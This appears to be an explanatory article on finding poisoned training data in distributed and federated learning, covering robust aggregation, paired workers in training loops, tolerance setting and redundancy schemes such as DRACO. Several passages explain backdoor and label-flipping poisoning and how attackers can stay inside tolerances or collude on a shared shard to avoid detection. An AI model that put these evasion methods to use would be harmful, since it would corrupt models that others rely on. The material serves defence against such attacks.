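# Detecting poisoned training data in distributed machine learning by cross-checking workers before aggregation

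## Poisoned data in distributed training

Distributed machine learning trains a single model on many computers at once. Engineers use it when a dataset is too large for one machine to process in an acceptable time, or when the data belong to many owners who cannot pool them. A central server coordinates the work and merges the results from the other machines, called workers, which each train on part of the data. Using many machines also gives an attacker more targets. Data poisoning means altering training data so that the model comes out wrong even though every machine trained it correctly. In a distributed system, the altered data may be on just one of hundreds of workers. The server can look for poisoned data before merging the results, mainly by using some workers to check others.

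### One round of training

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *From Distributed Machine Learning to Federated Learning*, describe the usual division of labour, data parallelism: every worker runs the same algorithm on a different part of the data. That part is the worker's shard. Training then proceeds in rounds. The server sends out the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each worker tries the model on examples from its shard, measures the error, and computes a gradient: a list of the same length that gives, for each parameter, how fast the error grows as that parameter increases. The workers send their gradients back, and the server averages them and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Tian, Zhang and colleagues, in *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the step for k workers as

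$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \frac{\eta}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i$$

where $w_t$ is the model in round t, $g_i$ is the gradient from worker i, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Then the next round begins.

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, in which each worker takes many training steps on its own shard before sending back the changed parameters. The server averages those parameters, giving more weight to workers with more data. A worker's update is whatever it sends, either a gradient or parameters, and aggregation is the merging of updates.

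When a server averages workers' gradients, a single worker can reverse the direction of training. Suppose ten workers train a model with one parameter, and nine of them report gradients that average 2, for a total of 18. If the tenth also reports 2, the average is 2. If it reports −2, the average falls to 1.6, and the model still moves the right way, but a fifth more slowly. If it reports −38, the average is −2, and the model moves at full speed in the wrong direction. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that when the server merges updates by any weighted sum with non-zero weights, one worker who knows the other updates can force the result to any value. For a plain average of n updates, the worker can produce the result U by sending nU minus the sum of the other updates, which here is 10 × (−2) − 18 = −38.

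A Byzantine worker is one that may send anything, whether by accident or on purpose, including false results coordinated with other workers. Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2024) point out in *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* that a malfunctioning machine can return arbitrary results just as an attacker's can, so a bad update is not necessarily evidence of an attack.

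### Who holds the data

In one arrangement, the server owns the training data and distributes shards of it to the workers. Training inside a datacentre works this way. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the system there can shuffle data freely among machines, and any machine can read any part of the data. *Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning* (2020) starts from this arrangement, with the server dispatching learning tasks and collecting the results. Because the server has the original data, it can give the same shard to two workers and check whether their results match. The 2020 paper links such pairs of workers into closed loops.

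In the other arrangement, federated learning, the data originate with the workers and stay there. McMahan and colleagues coined the term for training on phones, which hold photographs and typed messages, including passwords, that are too private to upload to a server. Each phone sends only its model update to the server. Hospitals or banks can train a shared model in the same way. Researchers in federated learning usually call workers "clients".

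The two arrangements also differ in scale. Avent and colleagues give a typical range of 1 to 1,000 machines for a datacentre and 2 to 100 participants for a federation of organisations. A population of phones can reach ten billion, of which the server might select between 50 and 5,000 for a round. A given phone will probably take part only once in training a model, and the server cannot address it individually, so any method that builds a record of each worker's behaviour has little data to use. A federated server also cannot inspect a shard or ask a second worker to repeat the computation on it without giving up the privacy that federated training was chosen to protect. It can still pass one worker's update to another worker for testing.

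### Where corruption enters

Corruption can enter at three points, the earliest of which is the source data before distribution. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. It also describes a case in which someone submitted many similar but not identical samples of one ransomware family to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, causing the service to misclassify it. When a server divides poisoned source data into shards, every copy of an affected shard contains the same poison.

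An attacker can also wait until the server has distributed the shards and then alter one worker's copy. This leaves the server's original and any copy on another machine unchanged. Or the attacker can leave the data alone and falsify the update on its way to the server.

In federated learning the first two points merge, because the worker's shard is the only copy of its data and there is no clean version to compare it with. For checking purposes, poison in a federated worker's data is therefore always poison in the source.

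Data poisoning means tampering with the source or with a copy, while model poisoning means sending a false update. Yu and Fang, in *Near Optimal Robust Federated Learning Against Data Poisoning Attack*, distinguish the two by whether the worker is honest. Under data poisoning, the worker carries out the prescribed computation on data that it does not know to be corrupt. This limits the attacker, since the update has to be one that some set of training examples would produce. In the ten-worker example, an honest worker with bad data might well arrive at −2 but is unlikely to arrive at −38. Yu and Fang therefore call data poisoning the weaker attack, though also the more practical one. Tian and colleagues also consider it more practical, because someone who merely changes labels needs to know nothing about the server's algorithm, the model's design or the other workers' updates.

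Averaging the workers' updates dilutes the effect of a single poisoned shard. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), a review of federated learning, cites quantitative work in which this dilution left poisoning by false labels largely ineffective. Zhao, Hu and colleagues describe two ways around it in *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019). An attacker can control many workers at once, or can train on poisoned data and multiply the resulting update by a large factor before sending it. The second method combines data poisoning with model poisoning, because the attacker also alters the update itself.

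### Label flipping and backdoors

In label flipping, the attacker keeps the training examples but changes their labels. Tian and colleagues relabelled pictures of coats as shirts on some of their 20 simulated workers, which were learning to classify clothing from the Fashion-MNIST image collection. With four of the 20 workers poisoned and the server using plain averaging, the trained model misclassified 18.69% of coats as shirts. Some of these errors would occur without an attack, since the two garments look alike in small grey images; in a related run with no attackers, the figure was about 8.3%. Here the attacker wants to cause a specific error. An attacker who only wants to ruin the model can change every label at random, but NIST observes that this may take a large share of poisoned examples, and that attacks on overall performance usually show up in routine accuracy figures.

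A backdoor is behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. NIST identifies BadNets, which Gu and colleagues proposed in 2017, as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class and assigns any image containing it to that class. It still classifies images without the patch correctly, so a check that measures only ordinary accuracy can miss the backdoor.

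An attacker can do either kind of damage without false labels. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) distinguishes dirty-label poison, such as label flipping, from clean-label poison, which an attacker uses when a certification process protects the labels and changes to the examples must be imperceptible. Malware classification is open to clean-label attacks because anyone can submit files, while antivirus software assigns the labels. According to NIST, clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples to work.

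### Robust aggregation and the exclusion of workers

One defence, robust aggregation, keeps every worker but replaces the average with a rule that limits how far a few extreme updates can move the result. The simplest rule takes the median of each parameter separately. In the ten-worker example, if the nine honest gradients lie close to 2, the median stays close to 2 whether the tenth worker sends −2 or −38. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one worker's entire update. If at most f of n workers are Byzantine, the server scores each update by adding up its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, and keeps the update with the lowest score. Krum's guarantee requires, among other things, that 2f + 2 be less than n, so a group of ten can contain at most three Byzantine workers. These rules limit the damage in each round but don't identify whose data are bad,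 so the same poisoned shard can return in the next round. Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, contrast them with filtering, in which the server tries to identify suspicious workers and excludes them before aggregation. *Robust Machine Learning*, a post by the developers of a defence called ByzShield, puts detection first, with robust aggregation as the fallback. A server that knows which worker is at fault can drop it from later rounds or give its shard to another machine, but a server that wrongly excludes an honest worker loses that worker's data.

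### When honest workers differ

Median and Krum both presuppose that honest updates resemble one another. They do if the workers' data are IID, short for independent and identically distributed, which means that all the shards are random draws from one common pool. McMahan and colleagues state the condition through the error that a model w makes. If someone deals the examples out to workers uniformly at random, the expected error on any one worker's shard equals the error on the whole dataset:

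$$\mathbb{E}[F_k(w)] = f(w)$$

A server that owns the training data can shuffle it so that each worker gets a similar mix of examples. In federated learning, the data usually differ from worker to worker, and researchers call such data non-IID. McMahan and colleagues simulated both cases by dividing a collection of handwritten digits among 100 workers, once after shuffling and once after sorting by digit, which left most workers with examples of only two digits.

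Avent and colleagues list ways that honest data can differ. Some labels are common in one place and absent in another. Kangaroos, for example, live only in Australia and in zoos. The same label can also cover things that look different, such as parked cars, which are covered in snow in winter only in certain regions. People may also give the same input different labels, for instance when they judge the sentiment of a sentence. Label flipping likewise changes the label and leaves the input unchanged, so a server that receives only updates may be unable to tell an honest minority that disagrees from an attack.

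Tian and colleagues tested robust aggregation on progressively less similar shards, with four or eight of the 20 workers scrambling their labels at random. On the clothing images, Krum lost more accuracy than plain averaging with no defence, though the median did better than averaging. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of colour photographs, the median was also worse than averaging in most cases. They suggest that discarding an unusual update also discards whatever only that worker's data contained.

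### Cross-checking

The alternative to comparing updates by distance alone is cross-checking, which uses one worker's computation or data to judge another's. Some papers call this cross-validation, but in statistics that term means splitting one dataset several times into training and test parts to estimate how well a model will do on new data. Zhao and colleagues use "client-side cross-validation" to mean testing each worker's update on other workers' data. *Trustworthy Distributed AI Systems* (2024), a survey, likewise describes clients that "cross-validate each other", provided they do not collude.

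The table compares three forms of cross-checking across the three entry points. For federated learning, poison in a worker's own data belongs in the "source data" column.

| Check | Source data | One worker's copy | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two workers train on the same shard and the server compares the results (*Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning*) | No: both copies contain the same poison | Yes, if the results differ noticeably | Yes, unless both workers send matching lies |
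| Workers test one another's updates on their own data (Zhao and colleagues) | Only if the testers' data are free of the poison and it changes what they measure | Only if it changes what the testers measure | Only if it changes what the testers measure |
| The server compares the workers' datasets before the main training (Yu and Fang) | Only if the poisoned shards stand out from the majority | Only if the altered copy stands out from the majority | No: the comparison is over before the main training starts |

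## Training the same data on two workers and comparing the results

A server that distributes shards can attach a checksum to each one. The strongest kind is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from the file (32 bytes in the widely used SHA-256 format). Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The researcher Florian Tramèr suggested to IEEE Spectrum that publishers of image datasets could list a hash beside each image's web address, so that anyone who downloads the image later can check that nobody has replaced it.

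Checking a hash works for a download because the person calculating it wants the right answer. When a server checks a worker, the worker calculates the hash, and a compromised worker can hash a clean copy of the shard while training on an altered one. The server can stop a worker from reusing a stored hash by sending a fresh random number each time and asking for the hash of the number and the shard together. A correct reply then proves that the worker still has access to the clean shard, but not that the worker trained on it.

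Hashes help when an attacker can change a worker's stored data but not its software. An honest worker that hashes its shard immediately before training will detect the change, as it would detect damage from a failing disk. Detection is harder when the worker's own reports may be false.

Cryptographic proofs and trusted hardware can both tie a worker's result to its data without anyone repeating the work, but both slow training down. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) compares a cryptographic proof system with the paper's own method, in which a second party repeats the training. One training step on 16 images took 22 minutes with the proof system and about 6 seconds with repetition. Trusted hardware is a protected part of a processor that certifies which program it ran, and an attacker who extracts the secret key from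 even one chip removes the guarantee for everyone. Srivastava and colleagues consider a customer who pays a company to train a model and later calls in an auditor. A server with many workers has a similar problem and can have its workers audit one another.

### Two results for every shard

*Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning* proposes a "cross-learning" mechanism with a basic scheme, in which the server does no training, and a second scheme, in which it does. One possible check sends every shard to two workers and compares their results.

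1. The server divides the training data into as many shards as there are workers. It gives each shard to two workers, and each worker two shards.
2. The server sends every worker the same current model. Each worker trains on its two shards separately and reports two results.
3. For each shard, the server measures how far apart the two reported results are.
4. The server compares this difference with a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement.
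5. If the difference is within the tolerance, the server accepts the shard's result for aggregation. If it is larger, the server treats the shard as suspect.

The usual measure in step 3 is the straight-line distance between the two lists of numbers, a and b:

$$\lVert a-b\rVert=\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j-b_j)^2}$$

Suppose a model has two parameters and the tolerance is 0.05. If one worker reports (0.50, −1.20) and its partner reports (0.51, −1.20), the distance is 0.01 and the server accepts the shard. If the partner reports (0.50, −0.80), the distance is 0.40 and the server doesn't accept it. Each worker has to report on its two shards separately because its partner on one shard usually doesn't hold the other. If the worker merged its two results first, the server would have nothing to compare them with.

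The server doesn't need to know what kind of poison to look for. A backdoor in one copy of a shard changes some of the examples that worker trains on, so the two workers' gradients can differ even if the finished model would pass an accuracy test. If both copies contain the same poison, the gradients match. This can happen without attackers communicating during training. For example, if the same malicious program relabels every coat as a shirt on two machines, two honest workers will compute the same wrong gradient.

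### Why the assignments form loops

If n workers each train two shards, there are 2n training jobs. Each shard takes two jobs, so there are n shards. We can draw each worker as a point and each shard as a line between the two workers that train it, so every point has exactly two lines.

A walk can start at any worker, follow one of its lines to the next worker, and leave each worker it reaches by that worker's other line. Every worker has two lines, so the walk can always continue. Because the number of workers is finite, the walk must eventually return to one it has already visited. That worker must be the starting one, since the walk has already used both lines of every other worker on the route. The route is therefore a closed loop, and any remaining workers form loops in the same way.

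*Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning* proves that its mechanism generates such training loops and sets up a mathematical model to find the best number of loops. The server can choose this number because it decides which shards each worker trains. It could arrange 20 workers in one loop of 20, four loops of five, or ten loops of two. In a loop of two, both workers train the same two shards, so two lines join the same pair of points.

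### Short loops are more often clean

If each worker is compromised with probability p, independently of the others, a loop of L workers is wholly clean with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself L times. The chance that at least one of m such loops is clean is

$$P = 1-\left(1-(1-p)^L\right)^m$$

For 20 workers and p = 0.3, the length of the loops makes an enormous difference.

| Arrangement of 20 workers | Chance that a given loop is clean | Chance that at least one loop is clean |
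|---|---|---|
| One loop of 20 | 0.08% | 0.08% |
| Two loops of 10 | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Four loops of 5 | 16.8% | 52% |
| Five loops of 4 | 24.0% | 75% |
| Ten loops of 2 | 49.0% | 99.9% |

Two honest workers rarely return exactly the same numbers, for reasons explained below, so the server has to know how much they normally differ before it can choose a tolerance. A clean loop provides a direct measurement of this on the current model and the machines in use, because all the differences inside it are between honest workers.

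The server can't identify which loops are clean, so it finds the largest difference in each loop and uses the smallest of these figures as a guide for setting the tolerance. If the largest differences in four loops are 1.2, 5.1, 6.3 and 9.0, the guide is 1.2, and the server might add 50% for safety and set the tolerance at 1.8. As long as one loop is clean, attackers can't push the guide above the largest difference in that loop.

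Compromised workers can lower the tolerance, though. Two of them in a loop of two can send identical results for both shards, which makes their largest difference zero. A tolerance of zero would then flag every honest pair whose results differ in the last digit. The server therefore needs a lower limit on the tolerance, which it could get from trial runs on trusted machines before training starts. Short loops also give the server fewer honest differences for setting the tolerance, since a clean loop of two supplies only two, compared with five from a clean loop of five.

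The percentages in the table apply when the attacker compromises workers at random. An attacker who knows the arrangement and can choose which workers to compromise needs only one in each loop to leave no loop clean, so four are enough against four loops of five. Against ten loops of two, six compromised workers can spoil at most six loops, so at least four remain clean. *Robust Machine Learning*, a later work on detection, tests against adversaries who know the whole defence and can change which workers they control at every step, as well as against randomly placed ones with little ability to collude.

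### What a mismatch reveals

If only clean loops mattered, the server should always use pairs, but with longer loops it can identify who is at fault.

Suppose workers A, B, C, D and E form a loop, and B corrupts both of its shards. The server finds that B disagrees with both A and C, while the other three pairs agree. B is the only worker involved in both mismatches, so if at most one worker in the loop is bad, it must be B. This also works in a loop of three, where B disagrees with both A and C, and C and A agree.

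In a loop of only two workers, A and B, comparing results can't identify which one is bad. The server finds the same two mismatches whether A or B corrupts both shards, so the results show only that at least one of them is bad.

Longer loops have their own weaknesses. A bad worker B can choose to corrupt only the shard it shares with A. The server then finds a single mismatch and can't tell which of the two is bad, because A agrees with E and B agrees with C. B avoids being identified but delivers only half as much poison. The server also can't assume that a loop has only one bad worker, only that each mismatched pair contains at least one. If A and B, B and C, and C and D all disagree, the bad workers could be B and C, A and C, or B and D.

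Loops of three and four serve both aims fairly well in the 20-worker example. With four loops of three and two loops of four, the chance of at least one clean loop is 89%, and a lone worker that corrupts both its shards is exposed whichever loop it is in.

No loop length helps against two compromised workers who share a shard and send matching false results. If B and C do this and report honestly on their other shards, the server finds no mismatches. When each worker is compromised with probability 0.3, both workers on a given shard are compromised with probability 0.09, which is an average of 1.8 of the 20 shards. The server can draw new partners at random every round so that attackers can't arrange in advance to share a shard, but two compromised workers who receive the same shard can easily find this out, for example by comparing its hash.

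Discarding every disputed shard wastes usable data. In the same example, an average of 8.4 of the 20 shards have exactly one compromised worker. If those workers corrupt everything they touch, the server will discard 42% of its data on average, even though it holds a clean original of every shard and an honest worker has trained correctly on each discarded shard. Voting among three or more copies can save these results but requires more computation.

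### The 2020 simulations

*Data poison detection schemes for distributed machine learning* reports that, in simulations of the basic scheme, detection raised the final model's accuracy by up to 20% for support vector machines and up to 60% for logistic regression. These gains are large, but they are best cases. Both methods were standard test cases in 2020. In their basic form, they separate two classes with a flat boundary, which is a line if each example has two features and a plane if it has three.

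The choice of models makes the workers' results easier to compare. In both methods the error is a convex function of the parameters, so its graph is bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys for two honest workers to end up in. Deep neural networks lack this property, so good results on the simple models don't show that the same tolerance, or any tolerance, would work on a network.

Accuracy is also an incomplete measure of detection, since a server could miss every backdoor and still show the same gain in accuracy. A real attacker who learns the tolerance can adjust the poison to stay just inside it, which simulated attackers do only if the experimenters program them to. The central question is then how much harm an attacker can do within the tolerance, which depends on how closely honest workers agree.

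### Why honest results differ

Some of the variation comes from deliberate randomness. Training a network usually starts from random parameters, goes through the examples in random order, and may switch off random parts of the network at each step (dropout). The server can remove most of this variation by sending both workers the same starting model, example order and random seed, which is the number from which a program generates its random choices.

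Two workers that share a seed may still generate different random numbers. Srivastava and colleagues tested a standard random-number function in PyTorch, a common machine-learning library, on five types of graphics processor (GPU). All five produced the same values for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961, an older GPU produced different values, and at 69,633 a second type did too. They solved the problem by requesting the numbers in smaller batches.

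The remaining variation comes from arithmetic. Computers store most numbers with limited precision and round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the sum. In one example, Srivastava and colleagues add 10.02, 13.162813186645508 and 0.2 in 32-bit precision, then round the total to 16 bits. Adding the numbers in that order gives 23.390625, while adding the first and third before the second gives 23.375. The exact total lies almost halfway between these two values, so a tiny error in the 32-bit sum determines which way it rounds.

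GPUs split large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of GPU split them differently, which can change the order of operations. Varying delays in reading data from memory can also change the order. With the same software, the same seed and PyTorch's deterministic settings, Srivastava and colleagues got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU, but training on different types produced different models.

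This suggests that pairing workers with the same type of GPU would be an easy precaution. If their results are identical to the last bit, the server can set the tolerance to zero and compare 32-byte hashes instead of the full results. Hashes can't show whether two results are close, because a single rounding difference changes the whole hash. The precaution needs testing on the actual machines. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *TAO* that repeated runs on a single GPU can also give slightly different outputs, and that fixing the software settings doesn't always prevent this. Srivastava and colleagues made results on different GPUs match exactly by having one machine record some of its rounding decisions for the other to copy.

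### Choosing the tolerance

Srivastava and colleagues also compared the effects of GPU type and data order by training pairs of models and measuring the straight-line distance between their parameters. The average distance was 1.1 (standard deviation 0.07) for pairs that differed only in GPU type, and 133.2 (standard deviation 9) for pairs that received the training data in different orders.

Suppose that a server compares 20 pairs of honest workers that use the same data order, and that their differences follow a bell curve with these averages. A tolerance of 1.24 is two standard deviations above the average. Each honest pair then has a 2.3% chance of exceeding it, and the chance of at least one false alarm among the 20 is 37%. At 1.38, four standard deviations above the average, that chance falls to 0.06%. If each worker shuffles its own data instead, the tolerance equivalent to 1.38 is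 about 169, roughly 120 times looser. Poison that moves the parameters by 50 or 100 could then pass unnoticed, although it would stand out clearly if the workers used the same order.

Comparing the models' outputs instead of their parameters narrows the gap between the effects of changing the data order and changing the GPU. Srivastava and colleagues measured a difference in outputs of 5.3 between data orders and 0.26 between GPUs, a ratio of about 20. Another drawback is that someone has to choose the inputs, which may not include any that trigger a backdoor.

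A loose tolerance has already undermined one verification method, proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues introduced in 2021. The trainer saves the model at intervals, and a verifier repeats parts of the training and checks whether its results are close enough to the saved models. According to Srivastava and colleagues, later studies showed that dishonest trainers could forge these records by exploiting the margin allowed for honest variation.

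Yao and colleagues compared two ways of setting a tolerance for rounding error. A server can calculate the largest error that the rules of computer arithmetic permit, or it can run the same operations on several types of GPU and record the distribution of the errors that occur. On four GPU types, the measured tolerances were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case ones for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The measured tolerances produced no false alarms and stopped every attack in the tests, even when the researchers made them three times looser. With worst-case tolerances alone, up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded.

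These tests covered inference, in which a trained model processes an input once. Yao and colleagues check individual operations, such as a single matrix multiplication, because worst-case error bounds become far too loose when combined across a deep network. Training adds another difficulty, because each step starts from the parameters the last one produced, so any error carries forward.

### From convex models to deep networks

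For a convex model, the server can sometimes calculate a tolerance that separates honest variation from a single false label. Take logistic regression with a small penalty on large parameters. Its error is

$$f(w)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i\,(w\cdot x_i)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the list of features of example i, $y_i$ is its label (1 or −1), and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose that the shard has N = 1,000 examples, that each list of features has length 1, and that λ = 0.01.

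The penalty guarantees that there is a single lowest point and that the gradient's length is at least 0.01 times the distance from that point. If both workers train until the gradient is shorter than one millionth, each is within 0.0001 of the lowest point, so their results are at most 0.0002 apart. This limit holds even if the workers use different random seeds or process the data in a different order.

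Suppose an attacker flips one label in one worker's copy. In logistic regression, this changes the sum in the gradient by exactly the example's list of features, whatever the model's parameters are, so the average changes by 0.001. The gradient of this error function can change by at most 0.26 per unit of distance, so the lowest point must move by at least 0.001 ÷ 0.26, or about 0.0038. Allowing for the 0.0002, the two results will be at least 0.0036 apart. A tolerance of 0.001 will therefore never reject an honest pair and will always catch the flipped label, provided the computers' arithmetic is precise enough to reach the stopping point.

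The comparison depends on both workers using the whole shard and training to the end. If each instead computes a single gradient from its own random sample of 100 examples, starting with all parameters at zero, two honest gradients will typically differ by as much as 0.07. The model's convexity doesn't prevent this, because the workers are using different samples. Flipping 30 of the 1,000 labels changes the full gradient by at most 0.03, so the server could easily mistake the poisoning for sampling variation.

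The error surface of a deep network has many separate valleys, and a very small change can decide which one training ends up in. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a network, changed one slightly, and trained both on the same data in the same order, with no other source of randomness. Most of their image experiments used ResNet-20, a small network, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. To see whether the copies had ended in the same valley, they checked whether the error rose along a straight line between the two sets of parameters.

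Changing one weight at the start of training was enough to send the copies into different valleys. The same changes had much less effect after only 0.5% of training. Halfway through, only very large changes, about a tenth the size of the network's initial random parameters, still separated the copies. A wider, shallower network and a slower increase in the learning rate at the start both improved stability, but even together they didn't remove the early sensitivity.

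Two networks can also compute the same function with their internal units in a different order, which makes their parameters look different. If this explained the gap, a server could reorder one network's units before comparing. Kwok and colleagues tried reordering the units, but it did not reduce the rise in error between the copies. They conclude that the networks had probably learned different functions.

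Two honest workers who train a deep network from scratch may therefore return very different models if their computations differ by one rounding error. The average distance of 1.1 between GPU types comes from particular training runs, so a server can't apply it to another network. Fine-tuning, in which workers continue training an existing model on new data, is generally more stable. But Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining made fine-tuning less stable for some language models. In fine-tuned language models, they also found little or no relation between how far apart two sets of parameters were and the rise in error between them. A tolerance based on distance may therefore be a poor test of whether two models behave alike.

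The server can avoid most of this by comparing results often. If the workers send a gradient after every step, both start each step from the same model, so rounding differences have no time to grow. They do grow if the workers take hundreds of steps between reports, as in federated averaging. Frequent comparison requires more communication and creates more chances for false alarms. With 20 shards and 10,000 rounds, the server makes 200,000 comparisons, so even if honest pairs exceed the tolerance only once in 10,000 comparisons, there will be about 20 false alarms.

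An attacker can also shift the model gradually while staying within the tolerance. Suppose the server averages the two gradients for each shard and then averages the 20 shards, with a tolerance of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.1. A bad worker that stays just inside the tolerance on both its shards can shift the model by up to 0.00025 per round. If it pushes in the same direction for 10,000 rounds, the direct shifts add up to 2.5, which is 50 times the tolerance. In a convex model, the honest gradients pull the model back towards the minimum and limit the damage. In a deep network, the shifts may move the model towards a different minimum. *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) argues that proving convergence is not enough for robust aggregation, because in a non-convex model with very many parameters an attacker can influence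 where training converges. A server that compares copies can look for this drift by adding up each pair's differences over many rounds, since a steady push in one direction will accumulate while rounding errors should largely cancel.

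## Finding which worker is at fault after results disagree

When two workers return different results for the same shard, the server needs more copies of the result to identify the faulty worker than it needed to detect the problem. Suppose that at most f workers (s, q or t in some papers) are faulty, whether because of an attacker, altered data or failing hardware, and that honest workers' results for the same shard always match, exactly or within the tolerance.

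### The number of copies needed

If f + 1 workers train a shard, at least one of them is honest. That worker returns the true result, so the server will detect a disagreement if any other worker returns a false one. With only f workers, all of them might be bad and send the same false result, in which case the server would detect no disagreement.

With 2f + 1 copies, at most f results are false, so at least f + 1 are true. These match one another and form a majority, so the server can accept their result and blame any worker that sent a different one. With 2f copies, f bad workers can all send the same false result while f honest workers send the true one, and the vote ends in a tie.

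Suppose there are three workers, A, B and C, and at most one is bad. The server gives a shard to A and B. If both report a gradient of 2, then 2 is correct and the server doesn't need C. If A reports 2 and B reports −2, one of them is bad, so C must be honest. The server then sends the shard to C. If C reports 2, B is at fault. With at most one bad worker, the server needs two copies of a gradient to detect a false result and three to identify the bad worker. With up to five bad workers, it needs six copies to detect a false result and eleven to identify the bad workers.

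### Voting in every round

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) describes a training system that computes each gradient 2f + 1 times in every round. The server divides the workers into groups of 2f + 1, and all the workers in a group compute the same gradients and send back their sum. The server takes the most common result in each group and adds these results together. With 45 workers, there are 15 groups of three when f = 1 and nine groups of five when f = 2.

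Comparing every pair of results would be slow in a large group, so the server goes through the results once, keeping one candidate and a counter. A result that matches the candidate raises the counter, and a different one lowers it. When the counter is at zero, the next result becomes the candidate. If more than half the results are the same, the final candidate is the majority's result.

DRACO can also use a cyclic arrangement, in which the server places the gradients in a circle and each worker computes 2f + 1 consecutive ones. Each worker then sends a single weighted combination of its gradients. Honest combinations fit a known mathematical pattern, so the server can use deviations from it to locate up to f bad workers and recover the correct total from the rest.

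Both arrangements use as few copies as possible. Chen and colleagues prove that at least 2f + 1 workers must compute every gradient if the server is to recover the exact total whatever f bad workers do. Suppose that only 2f workers compute a certain gradient, whose true value is either 1 or −1. If it is 1, f of these workers can behave as though it were −1, and if it is −1, the other f can behave as though it were 1. The server receives the same messages in both cases, because the remaining workers never handled that gradient. Any decoding rule therefore gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in at least one. Exact recovery thus requires at least 2f + 1 workers in total, so the bad workers must be a minority.

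Chen and colleagues tested DRACO on 45 rented cloud machines, with one, three or five randomly chosen workers sending false gradients in each round. They compared it with the geometric median, a robust aggregation rule that finds the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. When the bad workers sent the true gradient multiplied by −100, DRACO reached 90% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs and the geometric median never did. With five bad workers and a large image network, DRACO's extra copies increased the time needed to compute the gradients from 1.6 to about 21 seconds per round. DRACO was still faster overall, because finding the geometric median took the server another 212 seconds.

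DRACO produces the same model as training without bad workers, so if the server's original data contain poison, DRACO reproduces the poisoned model. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) keeps the cyclic assignment but merges the workers' messages with a robust aggregation rule, which reduces the error but does not guarantee exact recovery.

### Extra copies only after a dispute

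DRACO makes enough copies to settle a dispute in every round, even when results agree. In *Randomized Reactive Redundancy for Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Parallelized Learning*, Gupta and Vaidya (2019) request the extra copies only when results disagree, an approach they call reactive redundancy. Their deterministic protocol has four steps.

1. The server assigns each data point in the round to f + 1 workers.
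2. If all the copies of a gradient match, the server accepts it. At least one copy came from an honest worker, so the gradient is correct.
3. If the copies differ, the server sends that data point to f more workers and takes a majority vote among the 2f + 1 results.
4. The server permanently excludes every worker that the vote shows to be wrong, and lowers f by the number excluded.

If f = 3, every data point goes to four workers, and a disputed point goes to seven. Once the server excludes one faulty worker, f falls to 2, and each point then needs only three copies, or five if it is disputed. After three exclusions, a single copy is enough.

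Disputes can occur in at most f rounds, because copies differ only if at least one is false, the vote exposes whoever sent it, and an excluded worker can't start another dispute. In a run of 10,000 rounds with f = 3, at most three rounds need the additional copies. An attacker loses a worker each time it forces the server to do this extra work, and no false gradient enters the model.

This limit depends on the same workers staying bad throughout training, as Gupta and Vaidya assume. If an attacker can take over a new machine after each exclusion, the number of bad workers never falls. A vote also can't show why a result is false. An honest worker with an altered shard loses the vote just as a lying worker does. The server could replace the altered shard with a clean copy and let the worker return, but a lying worker could return the same way, and the limit of f disputes would no longer hold.

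Gupta and Vaidya measure computation efficiency, the number of gradients used to update the model divided by the number computed. It is 1/(f + 1) in a round without disputes and at worst 1/(2f + 1). For f = 3, these are 25% and about 14%. They also propose a version that needs less computation because it checks only in randomly chosen rounds.

Workers can save communication by combining gradients before sending them. In an example by Gupta and Vaidya with f = 1, three workers each compute two of the gradients g₁, g₂ and g₃, but send only one message each:

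$$c_1=g_1+2g_2,\qquad c_2=g_3-g_2,\qquad c_3=-g_1-2g_3$$

The server can calculate the total from any two messages:

$$g_1+g_2+g_3=c_1+c_2=-(c_2+c_3)=\tfrac{1}{2}(c_1-c_3)$$

If the gradients are 1, 2 and 3, the honest messages are 5, 1 and −7, and all three calculations give 6. If worker 3 sends −5 instead, they give 6, 4 and 5. The server can tell that something is wrong but not which worker is at fault, because the correct total is 6 if it is worker 3, 4 if it is worker 1 and 5 if it is worker 2. The server then has each worker compute the gradient it lacked and report what the other two should have sent. This gives three versions of every message, and the two honest workers' versions form a majority against worker 3's.

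### Patterns of agreement across shards

If seven of 15 workers may be bad, assigning each shard to 2f + 1 workers means that every worker trains on every shard. Konstantinidis and colleagues typically assign each shard to only three workers and look for the bad ones by comparing which workers agree across many shards. Their method, Aspis, creates one shard for every possible group of three workers. With seven workers in total, this makes 35 shards, and any two workers share five of them.

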